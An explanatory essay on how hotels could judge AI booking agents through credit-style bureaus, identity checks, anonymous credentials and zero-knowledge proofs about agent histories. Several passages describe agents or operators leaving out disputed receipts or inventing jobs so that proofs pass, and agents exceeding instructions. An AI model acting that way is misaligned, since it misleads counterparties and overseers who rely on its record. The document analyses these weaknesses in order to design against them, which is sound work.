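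The best-known failure of a credit bureau happened in 2017, when attackers broke into Equifax, one of the three national bureaus in the United States. They stole personal data on about 147 million people, including names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Most of these people had never chosen to deal with Equifax, which got their data from lenders. The attackers got in through the website where people disputed errors, which ran software with a known flaw that Equifax had failed to patch. In 2019, Equifax agreed to a settlement of at least $575 million. This supports the argument that an identifiable bureau can be made to pay for its failures, but the money could not make the stolen data private again, and victims could not change details such as their birth dates.

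The third problem is that new kinds of readers start using the files. US employers can buy credit reports on job applicants, although a record of loan repayments was not designed to show who would be good at a job. In 2010, an official from TransUnion, another national bureau, told Oregon legislators that the company had no research linking credit reports to job performance or fraud. When employers use these reports for hiring, the Act requires them to get the applicant's written permission, and usually to provide a copy of the report before rejecting the applicant because of it. But an applicant who refuses permission may be turned down for the job, so the permission requirement gives little protection.

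A bureau for AI agents would face the same temptation to allow new uses of its records. An employer could learn from an AI travel agent's record how often an applicant cancels at the last minute, and an insurer might want to know the reasons. Restricting the records to a closed list of uses protects people only as long as legislators keep the list short.

### Holding the name and checking permission

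A record-keeper for agents could hold much less than a credit bureau does. For their identity-binding proposal, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the hidden identity. If needed, a counterparty could ask the intermediary to reveal the identity or use it on the counterparty's behalf. After the flood in the bathroom, for example, the intermediary might forward the repair bill to the guest without telling the hotel who the guest is. Internet providers already play a similar role when they identify customers for a criminal investigation.

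An intermediary like this would not need the booking history. One body could hold names and another could hold records of conduct under pseudonyms, so a thief would have to break into both to get the kind of data Equifax lost in one breach. Pseudonyms would not fully protect the traveller, since a detailed enough list of trips may identify them anyway.

Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to ask for a name and under what conditions, which matters a great deal to a whistleblower or somebody hiding from a violent partner. They also warn that bodies that vouch for agents may be incompetent or captured by the companies they check. Their example is TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't perform the checks it claimed to. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. A checker has a reason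 to be lenient when it is paid by the companies that need to pass.

Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, asks instead how an organisation can safely accept a request from an agent at all, in an August 2026 briefing for public services and established businesses. The name "Know Your Agent" echoes the "know your customer" rules that make banks verify who their clients are.

He proposes three checks on every consequential request. The service first verifies the operator's digital signature. It then checks that the user has given permission for this exact action and hasn't cancelled that permission. Finally, it applies its own limits, such as a spending cap or a fresh request for confirmation before anything irreversible. If the request passes, the service acts and sends the user a receipt, so the user can see, stop or challenge what the agent did. Otherwise it refuses and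 gives a reason.

None of these checks requires a history. An agent with a perfect record can still exceed its instructions or be taken over by a hacker, and a spending cap limits the damage in both cases. But the checks don't show the hotel whether the guest will turn up, because a user can validly authorise a booking and then stay at home.

Any scheme of this kind also has trouble with agents that don't identify themselves. Loosemore points out that some agents work inside the user's own browser or phone, where the service may see only an ordinary logged-in customer. He therefore wants limits on the action itself, which apply whoever is clicking, but a bureau has no equivalent fallback.

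### What companies had launched by late 2026

The schemes companies have launched mostly deal with identity and permission. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, registers agents and gives them special payment credentials in place of a card number. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, has approved agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from malicious bots. Loosemore thinks these payment schemes show that signed instructions, restricted means of payment and proper records can work together, but he doesn't know whether the approach will work for housing or health services.

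Another project, the Agent Name Service, adapts the system that matches website names to servers. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, says it lets a business verify who operates an agent and whether its owner or software has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells website names and contributed to the standard, so he has an interest in its success. Still, the service could show that an agent's program has changed since its past bookings, which a record of those bookings can't do.

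None of these is a credit bureau for agents. The hotel could use them to confirm that the program is genuine and has permission to book, but would learn nothing about the upheld dispute. Even the infrastructure for verifying agents and their permissions did not yet exist at scale in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's trade-press article *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent*. NIST, the US standards agency, had started an initiative on agent standards only that February.

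### Is a score on an agent a report on its user?

If somebody builds a bureau for agents, it may legally count as a credit bureau. The US Act protects a "consumer", defined in govinfo's text as an individual. Software is not an individual, but the travel program's record is also a record of its one user, so the Act might still apply.

A consumer report has to contain information that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The guest's number of no-shows seems to qualify because it describes the guest's habits, but the number of times the program filled in a form incorrectly probably does not. The late cancellation could go either way, depending on whether the user changed plans or the program missed the deadline by itself.

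The information must also help somebody decide whether the individual is eligible for personal credit, insurance, a job or something else on the Act's list of permitted purposes. That list includes business transactions the consumer initiates. A user who tells a program to find a room has arguably initiated the booking, though Congress wrote the Act long before software could make bookings for people.

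Finally, the report must come from a consumer reporting agency, which is a body that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply reports to others, for money or as a non-profit cooperative. A company that sells scores on personal agents would fit this definition fairly well. A hotel that tells another hotel only about its own dealings with a guest would not be making a consumer report, because the Act excludes such reports. ERC-8004's registry is an awkward fit, since nobody runs it or charges for reading it, but a company that sold scores calculated from the registry's ratings could well be covered.

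The answer is different for agents that work for businesses. Wolters Kluwer's *Consumer Reporting Agencies*, a compliance guide, explains that an organization that has information only on corporations and partnerships is not a consumer reporting agency. A score for an operator with a million users would probably fall outside the Act too, because it contains almost no information about any one user.

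A score on an agent that serves one person is probably a report on that person when it reflects their behaviour and a business uses it to decide whether to deal with them. Until a court rules otherwise, a scoring company could argue that it rates only software. It could strengthen that argument by averaging scores across many users, but the average would be much less useful to a hotel that wants to know about one guest.

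European law reaches a similar result more directly. The GDPR's definition of profiling covers the automated use of personal data to evaluate somebody's reliability, behaviour, location or movements. A score based on one traveller's bookings easily fits that definition if somebody can connect it to the traveller. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that if hotels' booking systems rejected nearly every agent below a certain score, the scoring company would be making the decision, provided that losing the room affected the traveller significantly enough. Losing one room might not be significant enough, but the Austrian customer's case was about a contract worth only €10 a month. The GDPR also sharply restricts automated decisions that use health data, so the company would need to be careful with the reason for that late cancellation.

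### Booking a room through a bureau

If such a bureau existed and the hotel were a member, the hotel would pay a small fee, certify that it wants the report for a booking and get a page without a name or a list of cities. The page would show 200 bookings, including ten that hotels held without payment. Nine of those ten guests arrived, and the tenth booking led to the upheld dispute. If the true chance of arrival is 90%, holding the room earns the hotel $40 on average (0.9 × $60 minus 0.1 × $140). Ten bookings are a small sample, but they involve the same decision the hotel faces, and real hotels reported them.

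The user can dispute the late cancellation, but that won't help much, because the entry is accurate. It leaves out why the program cancelled late, and the user can supply the reason only by adding a statement about the hospital to a file that other hotels will read.

If the US Act applies and the hotel refuses the booking because of the report, the hotel must notify the user. The notice would probably go to the program, which may already have found another room. Unless the program passes the notice on, the user may never find out that there is a file to dispute.

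The public would see nothing, and the hotel would see only the counts. But the bureau would have to know about all 200 bookings to count them, and if it logged enquiries as the Australian one did, it would also have a list of the hotels where the user tried to get a room and failed.

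## The case for anonymous credentials

A credit bureau has to see all 200 bookings to count them. The travel program could instead carry the evidence itself, in a form that shows a hotel only what it needs. Chaum's *Security Without Identification* (1985) proposed this for consumers. He feared that companies and agencies would build a "dossier society" by matching their files, and he wanted people to use a different pseudonym with each organisation. People could move a signed statement from one pseudonym to another, so an organisation could still check what mattered to it, such as whether someone repaid their debts.

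A statement like that is an anonymous credential. Its holder can prove it is valid without revealing who they are or letting anyone link one use to another. A hotel could check that the program is in good standing without learning who the traveller is or where else they have stayed, and there would be no central file of bookings to steal.

### One pseudonym per site

Chaum explained the idea with envelopes. You write all your pseudonyms on a slip of paper and seal it in a carbon-lined envelope whose window shows only the pseudonym you use with your bank. The bank stamps a pattern across the outside, and the carbon copies it onto the whole slip. You then move the slip to an envelope with a different window, so a shop sees the pseudonym you use there with the bank's stamp beside it.

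Modern versions replace the paper with numbers. The user's device picks a secret key, *x*, and sends it in disguised form to an issuer, such as a bank or a government office. The issuer checks the applicant and signs the key without seeing it. When the device later visits a site, it shows that it holds a signed key by sending a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The device doesn't send the signature itself, because that is a unique number and would identify the user just as a name would. It makes a new proof for each visit, so the proofs don't match one another.

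If a site needs to recognise returning visitors, the device also computes a pseudonym:

*P* = *H*(site)ˣ

Here *H* is a public function that turns the site's name into a number. The device uses a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a power is easy but working backwards is very hard. In a toy version, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the hotel's name becomes 2, an airline's name becomes 3 and the secret key is 7. The hotel sees 13, the remainder from 2⁷ = 128, and the airline sees 2, the remainder from 3⁷ = 2,187. Each sees the same number on every visit. With numbers this small, anyone could try all the keys, but real keys are far too long for that, and no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to tell whether two pseudonyms share a key. A large quantum computer could, even with pseudonyms saved years earlier. By contrast, no amount of computing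 could link Chaum's original pseudonyms.

The device must also prove that the key in *P* is the one the issuer signed. So if the issuer gives each person only one credential, each person gets exactly one identity per site. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proposed "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers" to achieve the same result and stop whitewashing, which makes everyone suspicious of newcomers. These identifiers are free, but their holders can't replace them. An intermediary signs one disguised pseudonym per person for each "arena", such as an auction site or a group of support forums. The intermediary knows who has collected a pseudonym but not which one they got.

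Friedman and Resnick point out that a wide arena gives people more history to judge by and makes a bad reputation harder to escape. But someone who sells sex toys may not want to sell children's toys under the same pseudonym. A hotel that was its own arena could recognise former guests but would learn nothing about strangers, while hotels that all shared one arena could combine their records and reconstruct a guest's travels.

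### Banning someone you can't identify

A record that follows people between sites without a shared pseudonym would avoid this choice. Good conduct is easy to handle because people willingly share a good reference, but they would rather discard a bad one.

Chaum's solution was to count missing proof of payment against the customer. In his example, a credit clearinghouse gives you a credential worth $100 of credit, which you use at a shop. When you pay, the shop gives you a second credential to take back to the clearinghouse. If you don't return one within a year, the clearinghouse assumes you never paid. It can't find out which shop you used, even if every shop cooperates with it. The same method could work for hotel bookings if hotels gave a receipt to each guest who arrived. But a hotel that forgot the receipt, or withheld it out of spite, would damage an innocent guest's standing, and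 the guest might have to reveal the booking in order to complain.

Tsang, Au and colleagues (2010), in *BLAC*, found a way to ban people directly. They had sites like Wikipedia in mind, where some editors need anonymity for their safety and where moderators often discover vandalism after the vandal has left. On each visit, the user's device picks a random number *s* and leaves a ticket made of *s* and

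*t* = *H*(*s*, site)ˣ

Since *s* changes every time, even the site can't tell which tickets came from the same person. If a moderator finds vandalism, the site puts the ticket from that visit on a blocklist. Anyone who wants to log in must then prove, for every ticket on the list, that their key didn't produce it. The vandal can't do this, so the ban works even though the site never learns who the vandal is or which other edits they made. Sites can also lift bans by removing tickets from the list. In an extended version, they can block only people who have several tickets on it.

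These proofs take time, and the work grows in proportion to the blocklist. On a dual-core desktop computer, logging in took 0.06 seconds with an empty blocklist and 1.19 seconds with 400 tickets on it. The researchers estimated that an eight-core machine could handle two logins a second with 1,600 tickets on the list. People edited English Wikipedia at about that rate in 2007, but a large booking site would need to handle many more logins a second.

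Later systems are faster but have other drawbacks. *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) greatly reduced the server's work on long lists. However, according to *ShadowBlock* (2025), when a site using SNARKBlock removes a single ticket to forgive a user, all the remaining users have to redo their proofs.

Hotels could share a BLAC blocklist by leaving the site's name out of the formula. But a hotel that borrowed just one other hotel's list would know that anyone it turned away because of the list had stayed at that other hotel.

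### Changing a record you can't see

Blocklists are also crude, since they record only offences. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller record, kept on the user's own device, that a site can change without reading.

Suppose the record contains a reputation score. The device publishes a scrambled value that locks in the record's contents without revealing them. With each post, the device gives the forum a callback, a ticket the forum can use later to send an instruction to the record. If moderators dislike the post, they publish an instruction such as "subtract five" beside that ticket on a public board. The device is supposed to check the board for its tickets and apply any instructions.

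A user who expects bad news would rather not check the board. The site therefore accepts a login only if the device proves that it has checked recently, perhaps within the past day, and that the updated score is high enough. Each update also cancels the previous version of the record, so the user can't go back to a better one.

On an eight-core desktop, a login that included checking one callback took the user's machine roughly a second and the server less than 3 milliseconds. A phone would probably be slower than the desktop. One server could handle 268 requests a second, while Wikipedia gets about 18 edits a second across all its languages.

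Shih and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's callbacks could expire after 24 hours, since editors make 90% of reversals within five hours. A dispute with a hotel can last weeks, so the hotel's callbacks would have to stay open much longer. For a traveller with three open bookings, the daily check would still take only about two seconds on the same desktop.

Fake praise is a harder problem, as it is for the public registry, because someone could invent hotels and use them to send "add five". In the Wikipedia example, only Wikipedia can adjust the score. If thousands of hotels could update a record, somebody would have to decide which hotels are real.

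### Credentials for agents

Companies that run websites have become interested in anonymous credentials because agents are hard to tell apart. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, describes the problem in *Anonymous credentials* (2025). Agents on the same platform share software and network addresses, so a site that blocks one attacker may also block people using the platform for ordinary tasks, such as ordering a pizza.

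The existing Privacy Pass system gives each user a batch of single-use tokens that nobody can trace back to them. But a site can't cancel the tokens of someone who turns out to be an attacker, and making tokens one at a time is wasteful. Cloudflare tested two newer designs. An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) lets its holder make a fixed number of requests to each site. Issuing one good for 1,000 requests took the server 1.35 milliseconds, compared with 99 milliseconds for 1,000 single-use tokens of the faster kind. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) contains a hidden balance. At each visit, the site checks that the balance is high enough and issues a new credential with the balance adjusted. The site can refuse to issue the new credential if it suspects an attack.

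| Design | What a site can do | User's time per login or request | Server's time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAC, 400 tickets on the list | Ban someone long after a visit | 730 ms | 460 ms | Tsang and colleagues |
| zk-promises, one callback | Change a score or ban someone until the callback expires | 716–1,123 ms | 2.8 ms | Shih and colleagues |
| ARC | Limit the number of requests | 0.7 ms | 0.7 ms | Cloudflare |
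| ACT | Change a balance during a visit | 2.2 ms | 1.8 ms | Cloudflare |

The tests used different machines, and BLAC's are from around 2010, but the gap between the first two designs and the last two is too large for hardware differences to explain. The faster designs are worse at handling reports of bad behavior that arrive late. A hotel, for example, discovers a no-show because the guest isn't there to present a credential. It could withhold the renewed ACT until the guest arrived, but the guest couldn't use that credential anywhere else in the meantime.

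In Cloudflare's small agent demonstration, a program got three credits and used them to look at a pizza menu. The versions Cloudflare tested require the issuer and the site to share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only on sites that use Cloudflare.

Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) followed with a broader design. It argues that sites don't need to know who visitors are, or even that they are human, as long as an attacker can't easily pretend to be thousands of them. Anything scarce could provide this protection, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, who work for Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, developed this into a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026).

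In MoLE, an anchor, a company that already knows the user, gives the user's browser an endorsement. The browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential from a moderator, the party that controls access to one or more sites. The moderator learns that one of the anchors it trusts vouched for the user, but not which one. It can then raise or lower the credential's hidden balance depending on how the user behaves.

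An agent can present its user's credential, and the user's access suffers if the agent misbehaves. The site can't tell from the credential alone whether the agent or the user is visiting. Alternatively, an operator can act as an anchor and vouch for its own agents.

All of this is at an early stage. Schlesinger reported that the designers planned to seek wider comments at a side meeting in Vienna. The IETF has created a mailing list for MoLE, which is a less formal step than forming a working group. In the July draft, the section on identifying which anchors vouch for troublemakers still consisted of a note to the authors.

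Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, apply the same methods to bots and acknowledge what the methods can't do. The April version of the paper used ARC, and the July version uses MoLE. Neither supports auditing a bot's behaviour. Sites also can't build a reputation for a particular bot from its behaviour, so the anchor has to judge the bots. The designs closest to use on the web would therefore keep an agent from sending too many requests, but a hotel would learn very little from them about whether the agent's bookings go well.

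### Wallets and proof of being a person

Governments are issuing digital credentials too. A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a Digital Identity Wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that lets people prove facts such as their age. The regulation calls for methods that stop others from linking a person's transactions when there is no need to identify that person.

In June 2024, a group of cryptographers including Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya, who had designed an influential anonymous credential in 2001, objected that the planned technology would not achieve this. The wallet would show an ordinary signature, and two sites that received the same signature could tell that they had the same visitor. Giving each wallet many single-use credentials would stop sites from matching visitors this way, but an issuer that kept copies of the credentials could still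 trace visitors with a site's help. The cryptographers recommended anonymous credentials instead.

There were practical reasons to hesitate. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) reports that existing anonymous credentials were hard to cancel on a large scale and hard to tie to the hardware in common phones. It recommends more flexible proofs that can do both. The July bot draft takes a similar approach with a system called Longfellow. An issuer signs an ordinary credential, and the holder's device can later prove that it has one without showing it. Governments might then get the privacy the cryptographers wanted without replacing the signatures they already use. Even so, researchers have been slow to get anonymous credentials into wide use. *Zero-knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation* (2024)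 attributes this partly to the difficulty of designing and deploying them, and notes that end-to-end encryption has spread much further.

AI has created another reason to want these credentials. In August 2024, Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let people prove to a website that they are human without saying who they are. Each issuer would give each person only one credential. Chaum had suggested something similar in 1985, with an "is-a-person" organisation that checked thumbprints to make sure nobody registered twice.

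Researchers have since worked on making and using such credentials. In 2025, Crites, Kiayias and colleagues published SyRA, a signature scheme that gives each person one pseudonym per context. *ZK-AMS* (2026) addresses how to admit people anonymously to blockchain platforms. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for every client, which suits agents better than requiring every visitor to be human. A hotel would still need other evidence that a guest will turn up, because many real people don't.

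### Lending, exclusion and small groups

The obvious way to cheat is to use somebody else's credential. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend theirs, since it would mean letting someone else use their true identity. That was reasonable in 2001, but people now routinely give credentials to software agents, which need them to act. An owner who rents a credential to a spammer risks losing access, but someone who rarely travels would lose little by being banned from hotels and might accept $20 for theirs.

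Limits on use make a borrowed credential less valuable. Schlesinger and colleagues calculate that someone with *E* endorsements who can make *X* requests before each ban gets *X* × *E* requests in total. Four endorsements and 50 requests before each ban would allow 200 requests, which is a nuisance but not enough to overwhelm a service. The limits help less with hotels, where each bad booking can cost $140. Locking the key inside a phone would make it harder to copy, but the phone's owner could still make bookings for strangers.

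Lost phones cause a related problem, because a banned person could use a replacement credential to start again. Tsang and colleagues suggest that people who lose a credential should spend some time using one that lets sites link their visits to each other.

A second objection is that the issuer can shut people out by refusing them a credential. Friedman and Resnick accept that the issuer for an arena would be a monopoly. If there were several, a person could collect an identity from each unless the issuers compared lists. They suggest auctioning the job, fixing the fee by contract and auditing the winner. These measures deal better with overcharging than with a government that refuses credentials to its critics.

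Mozilla makes the opposite choice. It wants many anchors, with sites choosing among them, because it objects to schemes that let device makers decide which hardware and software can use the web. People without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account. But someone with accounts at five anchors may get five chances, and since moderators can't see which anchor vouched for whom, they have to start everyone at the level that suits the weakest anchor. This tradeoff seems good for reading news sites, but it is worse for hotels that want a ban to last.

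People who can get a credential can still lose it unfairly. Chaum imagined clearinghouses passing "no serious abuse" credentials up a hierarchy, so one bad report could lead many organisations to refuse someone. He suggested leaving time to correct errors and hear grievances before the refusal took effect.

Anonymity also depends on having enough other people to hide among. If a travel club for dialysis patients issues credentials and a hotel accepts only that club's, every guest who presents one reveals a medical condition. If the hotel accepts credentials from 30 issuers and the proof hides which one signed, the hotel learns much less. A dishonest issuer could defeat this anonymity by signing each customer's credential with a different key. Timing can also identify people, for instance when somebody uses a credential seconds after collecting it.

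Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that browsers refuse to use a credential until enough people have the same kind, and check that everyone sees the same keys. These precautions are sensible but make things difficult for a new issuer, whose first customers may be unable to use their credentials until enough others join.

### A hotel that learns only "yes"

Suppose the travel program carries a hidden record that real hotels can update, and the hotel requires a score above a certain level. The program can prove to the hotel that its score qualifies without revealing the 200 bookings, the upheld dispute or the names of any other hotels.

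The hotel can judge whether a "yes" is good enough by recording how many guests with qualifying scores arrive. If 85 of the last 100 did, holding a room for the next one earns $30 on average (0.85 × $60 minus 0.15 × $140). But the hotel can't distinguish a guest who almost always turns up from one who barely qualifies. For that, it would need a more detailed proof about their bookings.

The program can check on its own device whether the score is too low and, if so, not ask. Nobody would end up with a list of the hotels that turned the traveller away, whereas a bureau that logs enquiries would have one.

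If the guest doesn't arrive, the hotel can use its callback to lower the score, though it still loses $140. If the guest arrives and floods the bathroom, the hotel can't use the credential to identify whom to bill for repairs. It would need a way to lift the guest's anonymity, or more likely it would use the name it took at the front desk. Hotels could still track the guest from city to city by comparing their guest lists.

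The late cancellation would still take a few points off the traveller's score. The traveller would never have to tell another hotel about the hospital, but no hotel could take it into account.

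## The case for zero-knowledge proofs about a history

With a hidden score, the hotel learns whether a guest passes, but someone else has decided how the score is calculated. The hotel wants to know how often guests arrived when a hotel held the room without payment. If the travel program keeps its whole history on the user's device, it can calculate the answer there and send it with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct. The hotel would learn the same thing it learned from the credit bureau's page, that nine of ten such guests arrived, and no bureau would have to hold the bookings.

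In theory, zero-knowledge proofs give both sides nearly everything they want. The hotel can ask about anything a computer can calculate from the records, while clients, prices and dates stay hidden. Businesses might value this even more than travellers do, since a purchasing agent's history shows who its company buys from and what it pays. RNWY's *Building a Digital Immune System for the Agent Economy* (2026), a blog post, describes a prototype in which an agent keeps its list of past jobs on its own machine and proves that at least 50 succeeded, with a success rate of at least 90%. As the post describes it, though, the proof covers only the arithmetic, so an operator could make up 50 jobs or leave out the failures.

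### From receipts to a proof

Suppose the program needs to prove that it has "at least 200 completed bookings, under 2% disputed, none upheld in 90 days". It has 200 bookings and three disputes, and the one upheld dispute is five months old.

After each stay, the hotel signs a receipt with its digital key. The receipt gives the agent's identifier, the date, the price, and whether there was a dispute and who won it.

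The program then arranges its receipts in a hash tree. A hash function turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same fingerprint. The program takes the fingerprint of each receipt, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and repeats the pairing until one fingerprint, the root, is left. With 200 receipts this takes eight rounds. Changing any receipt would change the root, so once the program has sent the root to the hotel, it can't swap receipts.

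The root is public, and so are the three thresholds, today's date and the list of hotels whose signatures count. The hotel also supplies a random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old proof. The receipts, the signatures and the exact totals stay secret. The proof shows that the program knows a set of receipts that

- produce this root,
- are all different and all belong to this agent,
- each have a valid signature from a hotel on the list, and
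- meet the three thresholds.

The hotel's computer runs a short check on the proof and the public values. A false statement has a negligible chance of passing. The hotel still has to decide whether it trusts the hotels on the list.

The 2% test doesn't require any division. With *n* bookings and *d* disputes, the rate is below 2% whenever *n* − 50*d* − 1 is zero or more. For the program that is 200 − 150 − 1 = 49, so it needs to show that a hidden number, 49, isn't negative. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system in which agents do this kind of comparison for each other. The program locks a number *v* into a commitment:

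*C* = *vG* + *rH*

*G* and *H* are fixed public points on a curve, and *r* is a random number that hides *v*. Commitments can be added and subtracted, so the hotel can combine the commitments to *n* and *d* into a commitment to *n* − 50*d* − 1 without learning either number. The program then proves that this last number fits into 32 binary digits. In this kind of arithmetic, a negative number wraps around to a very large one, which wouldn't fit.

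On one ordinary processor core, Gopalakrishna's system took 6.2 milliseconds to prove that a hidden number fits into 32 bits and 1.0 millisecond to check the 608-byte proof. The test case was a trader's order that had to stay under a limit, so it involved a single number rather than many receipts.

Checking the hotels' signatures inside the proof takes more work. *zk-X509* (2026) gives a figure of about 5.5 million processor cycles for checking one signature of the common RSA-2048 type, so 200 would take 1.1 billion. Signatures designed for such proofs take less computation. The time can be roughly estimated from zk-promises, the system with hidden scores, where each extra callback that a user checks adds 0.24 to 0.42 seconds on a desktop computer. If a receipt took about as long, 200 of them would take 48 to 84 seconds. That is slow for a booking page, but the program could do most of the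 work before anyone asks for the proof.

### Leaving out the bad receipts

The program chooses which receipts go into the tree. A worse agent with 260 bookings, 40 of which led to disputes, could leave out 38 of the disputed ones, build a tree from the other 222 receipts and prove that under 1% of them were disputed. Every step of that proof would be valid. Cryptocurrency exchanges that prove they can repay their customers have the same problem. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) points out that an exchange can leave some customers' accounts out of the tree, which makes its debts look smaller without invalidating the proof.

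Leaving out receipts makes "at least 200 completed bookings" harder to prove, but it makes "under 2% disputed" and "none upheld" easier. *Signatures of Reputation*, by Bethencourt, Shi and Song, avoids the problem by supporting only claims of the first type. Users collect votes and prove that at least a given number of different people voted for them, without revealing who. Nobody can lower a total, and Bethencourt and colleagues left negative feedback, which a hotel worried about no-shows needs, as the main open problem.

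One fix is to require the program to number its bookings in order as it makes them, before anyone knows how the stays will go, so that a missing receipt leaves a gap. *HANSARD* (2026) uses this method for logs of agents' actions. But the program could show receipts only up to number 199 and hide the later ones. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) handles this with signed checkpoints, which show how far the numbers had reached. The program could also give number 147 to bookings at two hotels and later show whichever receipt is better.

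*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) tested these methods on a log of 10,000 events. When each entry contained the fingerprint of the one before it, a checker detected deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed the deletion at the end of the log, where no later entry exists to reveal the change. Sealing the entries in batches fixed this. When a log was split into two versions, each still looked valid, and detecting the split required a copy of the fingerprints kept outside the log.

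Each hotel could also countersign a running total, such as "201 bookings, three disputes". The program would then gain nothing by deleting an old receipt, because the total already includes it, but it might present an earlier total instead. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that a chain of records is only as reliable as the outside witness that holds its latest link. Plain totals would also show every hotel how much the user travels. The hidden record in zk-promises avoids both problems.

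That protection requires the user's device to remember every action for which a callback is still open, and Shih and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who seizes the device can see those actions. For a traveller, that could be several weeks of hotels. They also warn in *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) that their software is full of security holes and is only for measuring performance.

A third party could keep a log instead. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and add it to a public log that the agent can't edit. The design, called Sello, is meant to let owners check their agents' actions, but an owner could also use the receipts to prove things to hotels.

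Figuera distinguishes between showing that receipts are valid and showing that none are missing. The log's operator might return ten receipts when there are twenty, the index might miss some, or the owner might search the wrong log. To guard against this, the operator could sign a statement that the results are complete, the owner could download the whole log, or services could send every receipt to several logs. Although the receipts are encrypted, each one openly shows which service signed it and a code derived from the agent's access token. If the agent used one token for a whole trip, anyone could see that the same customer had dealt with a hotel and then a clinic. Using a new token each time would prevent this, but would make it harder to show that no receipts were missing.

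*ClaimReceipt* (2026) states that registering transactions in advance exposes later omissions, but that no receipt system can detect transactions that somebody keeps from the witness. A proof about 200 bookings therefore covers only bookings with hotels that take part.

### Whether the receipts are true

Even a complete set of receipts can contain false ones. A proof guarantees that the program did the calculation correctly, not that the inputs were true. In *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026), participants who help to train a shared model prove that their quality score is above a threshold, without revealing it. But the proof doesn't check that the coordinator issued the score, so a participant could make up a high score and produce a valid proof. Requiring the coordinator's signature on the score would prevent this. Gopalakrishna considers the source of the data, rather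 than the computation that proving requires, to be the main limit on such systems.

Signatures from counterparties are the most direct source. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that if an outside source signs its answers, someone can prove in zero knowledge that they did any given computation on those answers correctly. The hotel also knows whether the guest arrived. But its signature shows only what it said, and it could report a no-show out of spite. Two friendly businesses could also trade with each other repeatedly and sign good receipts. Hasan, Brunie and Bertino call this ballot stuffing in *Privacy Preserving Reputation Systems based on Blockchain and other Cryptographic Building Blocks*. They reviewed 40 systems published from 2003 to 2020 and found that most ignored some of the common attacks.

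Getting hotels to sign anything may be even harder. Figuera says services have no reason of their own to issue Sello receipts, and that adoption in 2026 is zero.

The traveller can use an authenticated web session to prove facts about past bookings without the hotels' help. The traveller's account page on a booking site lists the bookings, but a screenshot is easy to fake. A recording of the encrypted connection can also be faked, because the site doesn't sign the page and the traveller's computer holds the keys needed to forge one. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains how a system called DECO addresses this problem. The traveller and a third party set up the connection together, so that neither has the whole key. The traveller then commits to the encrypted page and can prove facts about it. In another design, the third party relays the traffic.

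*VET Your Agent* (2025) applies the idea to agents, using a notary that signs a commitment to the session without seeing its contents. According to *πCreds* (2026), several such systems are already in production, and websites don't have to change anything. An account page also makes it harder to omit bookings, since it lists every one made through that account, though the traveller may have another account. However, a notary that colluded with the traveller could help forge a page, and long sessions involve a lot of overhead. *TrustedARI* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive when an agent working through an intermediary has to prove an entire query and response.

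Secure hardware is the fastest option for large amounts of data. A protected area of a processor runs a program and signs a statement identifying that program. The program could log in to the booking site and count the bookings. The hotel must then trust the chip's maker and know that nobody fed the program a fake page, so the program has to open its own encrypted connection to the site. Gopalakrishna links the hardware's statement to the zero-knowledge proof so that nobody can replace either one, but tested this only with a software stand-in for the hardware.

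A session with a large booking site looks like the most practical source today for a simple count of bookings. Disputes may never reach the site, so for those there is no good substitute for the hotel's signature.

### Proving which model ran

Zero-knowledge proofs of AI usually show that a particular model produced a particular output, rather than anything about a history. A hotel could use one to confirm that the program still uses the model with which it earned its record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) notes that "a model can correctly compute a hallucination," so the proof wouldn't show that any guest arrived.

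In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) designed zero-knowledge proofs for companies that sell access to a model and might secretly substitute a cheaper one. The design explicitly doesn't cover whether what outside tools return is true, so a booking site's false confirmation would not be caught. With the default settings, a provider could also skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

These proofs are far more expensive than proofs about a few numbers:

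| What the proof or receipt shows | Time to make | Time to check | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service's signed record of one agent action | 0.45 ms | 0.28 ms | Figuera |
| A hidden number fits into 32 digits | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | Gopalakrishna |
| A hidden account is in good standing | 316–558 ms | 2.8 ms | Shih and colleagues |
| A model with 0.6 billion parameters produced a response | 450 s | 10 ms | Song |
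| A model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens | 803 s | milliseconds to seconds | Xia and colleagues |

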